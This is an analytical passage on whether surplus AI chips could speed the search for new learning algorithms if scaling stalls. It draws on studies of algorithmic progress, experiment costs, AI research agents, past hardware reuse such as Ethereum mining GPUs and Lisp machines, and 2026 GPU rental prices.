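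The experiments have been growing, though, with compute rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a measurable number of operations. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, or about $1.4 million at the same rental price. A lab with a million H100-equivalents could still do some 13,000 projects of that size in a year. The world's stock of AI compute has lately grown at almost the same rate, 2.6-fold a year, so the new chips may have been used to run bigger experiments and hardly any extra ones. Researchers may have needed the bigger experiments, or they may just have used the chips they had. Barnett's data don't show which, but he concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

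### What small tests can miss

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model and hope that the result carries over to a large one. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer in a single code base and found that most made no meaningful difference. An impressive small result can therefore be an accident of one team's setup. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues, also at Google, compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one at one size wasn't always the best at another, which means that a small test can rank ideas in the wrong order.

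Other researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find where the savings came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, such as older methods of encoding word order or adjusting the parameters. Most of the modern parts each saved less than half the compute. The modern transformer as a whole needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, its recurrent predecessor. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, but the measured saving was smaller because the effects of several changes overlap.

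Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A transformer with older parts improved at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the savings from the modern parts stayed roughly constant.

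A saving grows like this when two algorithms have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose that the part of the error that more compute can remove follows these laws:

old error ∝ C^(−a)

new error ∝ C^(−b)

Let f(C) be the factor by which the new algorithm cuts the compute needed to match the old one at compute C. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If the old and new algorithms have the same scaling exponent, the new one saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their transformers. If an older algorithm had an exponent of 0.07, a number chosen for illustration, the saving would grow by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in compute.

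They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treated as the typical scale of a notable model in 2023. The shares in the table are calculated from logarithms because the savings multiply together.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that save the same at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
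| All together | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two rows, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain. The second row is a correction to a 2020 recommendation by OpenAI researchers to put most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 tests. Those tests would not have exposed it, because following the wrong advice did almost no harm at small scale.

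The 88% figure is much less certain than the measurements behind it. A transformer with 29 million parameters takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the extrapolation covers roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the first two rows still supplied most of the gain when they raised or lowered the difference in exponents by 25%, but they also note that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000.

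A gain that grows with scale can still be visible at small scale. A modern transformer was well ahead of the LSTM even in tests so small that an H100 could run one in about four minutes. The 2017 version would have had a smaller lead, but its inventors still noticed it on eight GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues also detected the difference in exponents with tiny models, by training several sizes. After a stall, researchers could train a new algorithm at several sizes too, and measure how fast its score improves with size as well as the score itself.

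This works less well when the slopes differ only modestly. Even with models at seven sizes, Merrill and colleagues couldn't tell whether their architectures scaled at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A search that drops every algorithm that does worse in small tests would miss these, and nobody knows how many there are.

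Henry Josephson and others at the University of Chicago's XLab came to a similar view with a simpler method. They classed improvements as compute-independent if they help at every scale, and as compute-dependent if they help only with a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three compute-independent improvements together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5 in tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Published estimates of the transformer's saving at large scale are 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of past savings.

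His example of an improvement that a small test would miss is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to do little. But an engineer could have predicted its value for large models by calculating the memory saved, without training one. Researchers may be able to use similar calculations in place of large tests for other improvements of this kind.

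The XLab team tested at only one small size and sorted the improvements partly by reading other papers, so its evidence is weaker than Gundlach's. Josephson also notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the transformer and its derivatives. Both studies therefore depend largely on one discovery and can't show whether the next important one would behave the same way.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He pointed out that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer labs could do the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment now often takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get. If Josephson is right, the chips matter most for intermediate-sized experiments, well below the scale of the largest training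 runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only to the extent that developers have the training compute to use it. In that case, automated researchers could invent much better algorithms and gain little until more chips arrived. If returns to scaling stalled, developers would already have the chips, so an algorithm that needed large scale would help much sooner than it would without them.

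### The price of testing an idea

A simple calculation shows when compute would limit the search for a better algorithm. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The table assumes 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio DeepMind recommended in 2022. It also assumes H100s that reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed and rent for $2 an hour. Rental prices change quickly, and the costs in the table change in proportion to them.

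| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost of one run | Runs for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 | $1.70 | 600,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $170 | 6,000 |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 5,300 | $10,700 | 94 |

One run per idea isn't enough. A new architecture often needs different settings from the transformer, such as how strongly each batch changes the parameters, and a good idea with bad settings looks like a bad idea. Researchers also have to repeat close results to rule out luck. With allowances for this, $1 million could pay for the following search:

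| Model size | Ideas tested | Runs per idea | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 20 | $333,000 |
| 1 billion | 200 | 10 | $333,000 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 3 | $320,000 |

The search is this cheap only because tests on the smallest models eliminate 98% of the ideas. If researchers could recognize a good idea only at 8 billion parameters, they would have to test every idea at that size, and $1 million would pay for testing 31 ideas. If they could recognize it only at the size of GPT-4, each run would cost about $28 million, and $5 billion would pay for testing about 180 ideas once each.

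An algorithm that ran slowly on the GPU, at 4% of the chip's peak speed, would cost ten times as much to test, so the same $1 million would pay for a search that starts with 1,000 ideas and finishes with one. Tests would also cost far more if they trained models for as long as developers now do. Merrill and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to 6 trillion tokens, and on the same assumptions each of the longest runs would cost about $350,000.

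Chips clearly don't limit the cheap early tests at a large lab. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments by late 2025. Five billion dollars would pay for the whole $1 million search 5,000 times, starting with 50 million ideas in total, which is more than any research team has. A university group with $10,000 could give 300 ideas the full 20 runs at the smallest size, but it couldn't afford one run at 8 billion parameters. Some of the people with unfashionable ideas work in such groups, which would benefit a great deal from cheap leftover chips if they could get them.

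The cost of renting chips does not include researchers' pay. If a researcher needed one day to code and check each idea, 10,000 ideas would take about 40 years. At any normal salary, that would cost more than the $1 million of compute, so a search made up mostly of small tests would run short of researchers well before it ran short of chips.

### Trading researchers for chips

If chips and researchers are substitutes, a lab with few researchers can make the same progress by using extra chips to run more experiments. But if they are complements, adding one without the other soon stops helping.

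In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. Their basic model implied that the two were substitutes. A second model, in which useful experiments must grow along with leading systems, implied that the two were complements. Four companies are too few to choose between these models with any confidence. The result depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative, which is also the unknown in the $1 million search.

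Labs already use a great deal of compute for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only a minority of that money went to the final training runs of models it released. If scaling stalled, a lab would therefore free more compute for new algorithms by redirecting the experiments it was doing to prepare for giant runs than by cancelling the next run itself.

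OpenAI can redirect compute quickly. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August, and that the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This shows that they had other experiments waiting for GPUs, which is some evidence that compute was limiting them. But they moved to closely related work that used the same tools. A lab would take much longer to fill the same GPUs with experiments on a new learning algorithm if nobody had yet written the code.

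The same report calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it will probably matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to its coding agents but says its compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear which of the two caused the record.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of research work, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to finish. If scaling stalls, extra chips would shorten that wait.

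### Letting language models search

If existing models could do the work of researchers, chips could supply both the labour and the experiments. ASI-Arch, a system that a team in China introduced in July 2025, tried this with model architectures. Language models proposed changes to a recurrent design, wrote the code, trained small models and used the results to propose further changes. The system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 each, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The team reported 106 designs that beat existing ones, and said the number of discoveries rose steadily with the compute spent.

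This is encouraging for the reuse argument because the same method could use almost any number of spare GPUs. However, all the designs were variations on one known family, and the team tested them only on small models. When a system tries well over a thousand candidates, some will beat the baseline by luck. The results are good evidence that language models can automate the early, low-compute part of a search, but much weaker evidence that they can find a learning algorithm unlike today's.

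Public contests offer a harder test because other people check the results. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) tracked seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model to a set error as fast as possible on fixed hardware. AI systems had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In another contest, for training an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, a typical gain for that contest.

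The lack of acceleration is puzzling, because a separate team reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result in all five optimisation problems it tried. Labs may be keeping their best discoveries secret. They may also be preventing outsiders from using AI this way. According to the same note, Anthropic said it limited how much its Fable 5 model would help develop leading language models. The note also covers results only up to mid-August, so it may understate what newer models can do.

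OpenAI's second report, from November, covers newer systems used inside the lab. Its agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

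The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A search for a better algorithm needs plenty of monitoring, which suits the agents. It also needs fast code for unfamiliar operations, and writing that code is probably more like the tasks they failed.

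Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have greatly overestimated such agents. His comparison implies that OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of only about 12 minutes at an 80% success rate, compared with nearly 27 hours when extrapolated from benchmarks. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and some may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But a search can succeed despite many failures if the system can recognise them. An agent that correctly codes one idea in three is useful when chips are plentiful, provided it doesn't mistake its own bugs for bad ideas.

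Agents seem to be weaker at choosing what to try. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff still criticised the agents' research judgement, and that when they sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans with them. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, staff said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This change took a few months, so if scaling stalls in 2027 or later, labs might by then have models that could contribute a good share of the ideas.

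Agents also use a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, while agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. That is about $420 per agent workday, a rough estimate because it divides a median by an average. If coding each of the 10,000 ideas in the $1 million search took one agent workday, the agents would cost $4.2 million, about four times as much as the experiments. A lab with its own idle chips would pay less than list price, but it might still use more of them to run agents than to test the agents' ideas.

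In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers already see agents as a substitute for a good deal of labour. In an outside review of Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

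Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of a famous conjecture, and language models have helped to settle some of those. According to the August note, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in 2026 to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on a 1998 list of major unsolved problems. A computer can check a proof or a counterexample quickly, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. But checking a learning algorithm requires training a model with it. If a model with 100 million parameters is enough, each check costs a few dollars and agents could search much as they do in mathematics. If it takes 8 billion parameters, each check costs thousands of times more, and a large stock of leftover chips would let the agents try many more ideas.

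## Past cases of computing hardware outliving its first purpose

Owners have had to find new uses for computing hardware before, with mixed results. Four cases are relevant to what might happen to AI chips if scaling stalls.

| Hardware | Built for | What changed | How much found a new use | Time taken | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Video games | Researchers found a second use while the first continued | AI adopted the whole product line | About five years from convenient programming tools to a breakthrough | Rewritten learning algorithms |
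| Ethereum miners' GPUs | Games, though miners bought them to earn cryptocurrency | The network stopped paying for their work | 5–15% could serve AI, by one estimate | Over two years for one company to convert about a tenth | New servers and better networks |
| Lisp machines | AI based on symbols and rules | Ordinary computers caught up, and demand for that kind of AI fell | Almost none | None | No practical route |
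| Optical fibre | Internet traffic that arrived late | Owners went bankrupt | A large part | Roughly a decade | New equipment at the ends of the cables |

### Graphics chips and neural networks

In the early 2000s a few scientists used graphics chips for other work, but they had to write their calculations as drawing commands. They supplied their numbers as images and read the answers from the colours of the pixels. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for programming its GPUs more directly.

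Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained neural networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores and 1 GB of memory. They worked with deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The published networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train networks with 100 million. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day.

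They had to reorganise the work to get this speed. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time, and copying the numbers to and from the card took the rest. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card and copied the training examples across in large chunks. Networks with large matrices ran up to about 70 times faster, but a design with many small ones ran only about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, a different learning method, they devised a parallel algorithm that ran 5 to 15 times faster than earlier methods.

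Even so, researchers were slow to adopt GPUs. Andrew Ng, one of the three, also worked on Google's 2012 cat-recognising network, described in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*. Google trained it on ordinary processors, presumably because it had so many of them. Later that year, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest after five or six days of training. Its developers split the network across two gaming GPUs because it was too big for the 3 GB of memory on one.

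Researchers' use of gaming graphics cards is good evidence that chips designed for one purpose can suit a very different algorithm, once someone has rewritten the code. It is much weaker evidence about reusing a surplus, because gamers kept buying the cards and funding a faster generation every year or two. Researchers could therefore buy cheap, mass-produced hardware from a healthy industry. If language models stall, the customers who fund new AI chips might stop buying them.

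### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum is the second-largest cryptocurrency network, after Bitcoin. Until 15 September 2022, it paid people called miners to have their computers guess numbers, and a correct guess earned the right to add the next batch of transactions to the record. Each guess required many reads from memory, which left specialised chips with little advantage, so most miners used gaming GPUs. That day, a change called the Merge transferred the job of adding transactions to people who put up coins as a deposit, and mining on Ethereum ended at once.

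Ethereum's switch to proof of stake in September 2022, known as the Merge, is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens to idle GPUs. It ended Ethereum mining, the main use for a huge stock of GPUs, less than three months before ChatGPT came out and set off a rush for AI hardware.

Nobody counted the cards, but the network's speed allows a rough estimate. A week before the change, the network was making 874 trillion guesses a second, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023). The fastest GPUs made about 100 million a second, according to *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), so miners must have had at least 8.7 million cards, less an allowance for a small number of specialised machines. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022) quotes a tally that equates 1.59% of the original mining power with 232,000 RTX 3070s,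 a popular gaming card, which implies a total of about 14.6 million. Many miners had slower cards, so the real number may have been higher.

Each mining guess read about 8 kilobytes from memory, so the miners' GPUs together read about 7 × 10¹⁸ bytes a second, as much as two million H100s can. But Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023) reported an estimate by Bitpro Consulting, a broker for miners, that only 5–15% of these GPUs could serve AI and related work. That is 0.7 to 2.2 million of the 14.6 million cards. The estimate comes from a single firm, but there are good technical reasons to believe the share was low.

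Memory is one obstacle to reusing cryptocurrency-mining GPUs for AI training. In late 2021, according to figures from a maker of mining software that McDonald cites, two of the most common cards were the RTX 3070 and AMD's older Radeon RX 580, each with 8 GB. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so an 8 GB card can hold a model of at most 500 million parameters, with no room for anything else. Most AI software also relied on CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, and about 45% of the GPUs in the same figures were made by other companies.

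Splitting a larger model across several cards would have been slow because the connections between them were slow. Miners' cards hardly needed to communicate, because each guess is independent of the others. A typical mining computer had about six GPUs, often on links that carried 1 GB a second or less. If the cards trained copies of a 500-million-parameter model together, each would have to send about 1 GB of corrections after every step, which would take a second or more. The links between H100s in the same server are hundreds of times faster.

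Most miners therefore looked elsewhere. Kiffer and colleagues found that mining power equal to at least 41% of Ethereum's moved briefly to other cryptocurrencies, but only 12% was still there more than five months later. Earnings for the same amount of computation had fallen by 88%. Other miners had sold their cards before the Merge. Prices of three popular Nvidia cards fell by about 60% in the preceding year, according to Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*. Falling cryptocurrency prices and the end of the pandemic's chip shortage probably contributed too.

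Converting cryptocurrency-mining GPUs to AI work could be slow, as it was at the Canadian miner HIVE. The company had 38,000 GPUs and reported in mid-2023 that 500 of them had earned $230,000 in a quarter, or $460 each, from AI and similar work, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models* (2023). By early 2025, about 4,000 GPUs were doing such work, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2025).

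After more than two years, during a GPU shortage, HIVE had converted at most about a tenth of its fleet. The 4,000 GPUs included some H100s, which came out too late to have mined Ethereum. HIVE was better placed than most miners because it owned professional cards with 16 to 48 GB of memory, but it still had to move its GPUs into new servers in better-protected data centres. Aydin Kilic, its chief executive, said in Bloomberg's *Crypto Miners Pivoting to AI Cloud Services May Face an Uphill Battle* that AI needed different motherboards, processors and software as well as more powerful GPUs.

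The idle cards would have been much more useful in the search phase. Training a test model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens fits easily into 8 GB of memory. An RTX 3070 can do about 40 trillion 16-bit operations a second in training, so at 40% of that speed it would finish the test in about 21 hours. A million of these cards could have run more than a million such tests a day.

Nobody seems to have documented an important new algorithm that came from this glut. Cheap cards may have made little difference to people who could already afford one. That would fit the evidence that researchers run short of time and ideas before they run short of chips for small tests. But researchers have found some use for older professional cards. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University used HIVE's A40s, a 2020 design with 48 GB, to study how to make language models more efficient, according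 to The Block's *HIVE stock surges 25% as Ivy League researchers train neural networks*.

AI clusters would avoid most of the miners' problems because they already have large memories and fast links, and a few companies own most of them. Small operators ran most of the Ethereum network, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge*. But miners bought only as much memory and networking as mining required, and AI companies also buy for their current work. Their clusters could therefore fall short too if a new algorithm needed much more of some resource than language models do.

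### Reusing the buildings and the power

Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine Bitcoin and similar currencies, so AI companies have no use for the chips. But AI companies want the mining sites, because they already have large connections to the electricity grid, which can take years to get.

Some of the space and power that Ethereum miners gave up went to Bitcoin mining within weeks. DSHR's Blog attributes a rise of about 20% in Bitcoin's mining power, which began 12 days after the Merge, to resources diverted from Ethereum. This probably overstates the shift, because an executive at a mining services company estimated the inflow at about 4% of Bitcoin's total, and cooler weather had also let Bitcoin miners run more machines.

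CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company sometimes described as a converted miner, grew by buying high-end GPUs and putting many of them in sites belonging to Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. Ethereum mining brought in 61% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*, but that was only $9.7 million, and the company had already started renting out chips for AI. Fortune's *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) describes CoreWeave's agreement to buy Core Scientific and quotes an analyst who thought miners were the only source of enough power and space. Core Scientific's shareholders later voted the sale down.

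Mining sites need a lot of work before they can house AI hardware. Jaime Leverton, then chief executive of the miner Hut 8, called it naive to think anyone could convert a Bitcoin mine as it stood, because AI customers need different cooling and far more reliable service. Hut 8 entered the business by buying an existing data-centre company for C$30 million, eight months before the Merge. HIVE's sites for AI and similar work, all in other companies' buildings, had 2.9 of the company's 452 megawatts in January 2026, according to the 2026 edition of HIVE Digital Technologies' *Management's Discussion and Analysis*.

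AI data centres already have the cooling and backup systems that cryptocurrency mines lack. If scaling stalled and a new approach needed different chips, its developers could install them in the same buildings and avoid waiting years for power.

### Lisp machines after 1987

Lisp machines are the main example of AI hardware that did not carry over to the next approach. In the 1970s many AI researchers wrote their programs in the Lisp language but had to share slow computers. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fifteen researchers shared one machine with 2 MB of memory, according to an insider's account in *Symbolics Lisp Machines*. Engineers there built a single-user computer designed around Lisp. Its hardware tagged each piece of data as a number, a list or something else, and checked the tags as programs ran.

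Symbolics and Lisp Machines, Inc. began selling these computers around 1980, and larger companies such as Xerox and Texas Instruments followed. Many buyers wanted to build expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. The market collapsed in 1987. *This week in The History of AI* attributes this to Apple and IBM computers that had become more powerful and were much cheaper. Expert systems had also disappointed many customers, who found them hard to build and maintain. In its 1987 financial year, Symbolics lost over $25 million on sales of $104 million.

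The machines were more adaptable than this account suggests. According to a history from the University of Lübeck, programmers could change the instruction set on early models by loading new microcode, the low-level code that defines what each instruction does. But microcode can only use existing circuits, and the ones buyers had paid extra for checked what kind of data the machine was handling, which neural networks rarely need.

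The hardware's age was a problem as well as its poor fit. AlexNet came 25 years after the 1987 crash, and by then any computer from that year was obsolete, whatever it had been good at. Even in 1990, a researcher who wanted to train a neural network could get more arithmetic for the money from an ordinary workstation.

Symbolics' software outlasted its hardware. Its graphics programs moved to another company's version of Lisp in the 1990s, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. This is some evidence that general-purpose tools from a failed approach can still be useful, though these mostly served people who kept using Lisp.

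A modern GPU handles a wider range of work well than a Lisp machine did, but its matrix units are similarly specialized for one kind of calculation. If the next approach to AI went back to symbolic search, those units would be of little use, just as the Lisp machine's hardware tags were of little use for neural networks. The move towards 4-bit arithmetic makes GPUs more specialized.

### Fibre from the telecoms crash

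People who expect an AI crash to leave something valuable behind often compare it with the telecoms crash of 2000–2002. In the late 1990s companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre in the United States. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many believed it was doubling every hundred days. Most of the fibre went unused at first, and several of the owners failed. Global Crossing, which had spent well over $10 billion on its network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million.

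Such a sale can lower the price customers pay. The first owner has to earn back $10 billion, and its creditors will press it to try. The buyer has to recover only a few hundred million, and if there is plenty of spare capacity, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of keeping the network running. Uses that were too expensive at the old price, such as free online video, then become practical. Researchers with unfashionable ideas might get access to a bankrupt AI company's cluster in the same way, unless someone else was willing to pay more for it.

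The comparison with fibre works badly for chips because they lose their value much faster. A cable laid in 2000 can work for decades, and its owner can make it carry far more data by replacing the lasers and receivers at each end. A chip's maximum speed is fixed when it is made. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, they will do 3.7 times as much computing per dollar after five years and almost 14 times as much after ten. Fibre could still be useful if demand took a decade to arrive, but most of the benefit of leftover chips would go to a training approach that arrived within a few years.

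Chips also use a lot of electricity, which can make even free hardware unprofitable to run. A month after the Merge, according to the tally on DSHR's Blog, a miner who paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour could not earn enough from any cryptocurrency to cover a GPU's electricity. McDonald estimates that the number of guesses per unit of energy nearly tripled between 2015 and 2022, so owners of the oldest cards paid the most for electricity per guess.

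Demand also differed. The customers who eventually used the fibre wanted what its builders had planned to sell, whereas if returns from scaling stalled, someone would first have to invent a new use for the chips. The buildings and grid connections of AI data centres are more like the fibre, because they last for decades and can take new equipment.

### A wider search for overhangs

AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to study the future of AI, looked for precedents more systematically in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The post starts from the worry that if chips kept improving during a five-year ban on AI progress, developers might leap ahead as soon as it ended. It looks for technologies in which an outside event halted progress, an important input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. It draws on a database with 135 entries,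 most of them on costs and production, and on 21 case studies, which together provided several hundred graphs.

The search found one near-match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they never quite returned to the old trend. The car reused hardware from another field, but hardly anyone had been spending money on the record, so nobody had been in a hurry to try jet engines.

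AI Impacts concludes that overhangs are uncommon and doubts that one would follow a pause in AI. In a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed the American navy between the world wars as another example. Someone replied that a navy's total tonnage mostly reflects the international situation rather than technology.

This result is weaker evidence against the reuse argument than it may seem, because the post deliberately leaves out pauses caused by a technology's own limits, and a stall in returns from scaling would be such a pause. Two of the excluded cases are closer to this situation. The capacity of optical cables stopped growing for a while because the next generation needed three improvements at once, then rose fast enough to catch up with the old trend. Particle accelerators went through three such waves, each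 with a new design.

New designs restarted progress in both fields, but AI Impacts didn't examine whether leftover equipment had helped. Old accelerator equipment sometimes did. CERN, the European physics laboratory, still uses a ring from 1959 as an early stage for its Large Hadron Collider, because the newer machine needs a beam that is already moving fast. A language-model cluster might have no similar role in training with a new algorithm.

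Some of the reasons AI Impacts gives for the lack of overhangs would also apply to a stall. When excitement about a technology fades, investors leave quickly, and skilled people take longer to return than money does. Chips would also improve more slowly if AI companies bought fewer of them. Jet engines kept improving without demand from racing cars because cars were a negligible part of their market, but AI companies are the main customers for AI chips. A reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may be unusual in being limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper anyway. That reply depends on chip makers finding other customers, though the chips companies had already bought would remain either way.

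### What a few cases can establish

Graphics chips became central to a field their designers never had in mind, while Lisp machines, which were built for AI, turned out to be worthless to the next kind of AI. Both outcomes are therefore possible, but the cases differ in too many ways to support a sensible probability for either. For example, the miners' GPUs had little memory, slow links and scattered owners, so nobody can tell from that one event how many of them AI companies would have used if their links had been faster but nothing else had changed.

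The choice of cases is also biased. People write about graphics chips because AI succeeded on them, and about Lisp machines because their failure was dramatic. They rarely write about supercomputers that a university handed to another department or sold for parts. A fairer test would list every large stock of specialised computers since about 1980 whose main use declined, and record what the owners did with each over the next five years. AI Impacts did something similar for trends in performance, but nobody seems to have done it for what happened to machines.

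## Whether the clusters would be idle, cheap and available

The Ethereum miners' GPUs lost their main use overnight because the network stopped paying for the work. Language models have paying customers, who would not leave just because the next model was no better than the last. A stall might therefore free far fewer chips than the total number in use. Rental prices give some idea of how much competition researchers would face for the chips.

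### What GPUs rented for in 2026

In March 2026, GPUs were very hard to rent at short notice. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs, looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. H100 prices on one-year contracts had risen almost 40% since October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers were renewing H100 leases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although Nvidia had since released much faster chips.

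Rental prices rose again in late summer. A Korean news article, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that renting an H100 cost 22% more in early September than a month before, according to figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were apparently renting old ones.

Measures of GPU rental prices disagree, partly because sellers advertise one price and negotiate another. In mid-October the median advertised rental price of an H100 was 29% above the price in completed deals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One SemiAnalysis index combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of private contracts (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*), so it can move differently from an index of completed deals.

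The rental market weakened in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for smaller clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100 and H200) from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX offered to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. By then, rental prices for the two main Blackwell chips were moving in opposite directions, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

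| Chip | Date | Price per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's hourly price | 정 |
| H100 | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed deals | EconoTimes |
| H200 | 7 September 2026 | $4.56 | Ornn's hourly price | 정 |
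| H200 | Late November 2026 | $6.53 | Market rate | Parekh |
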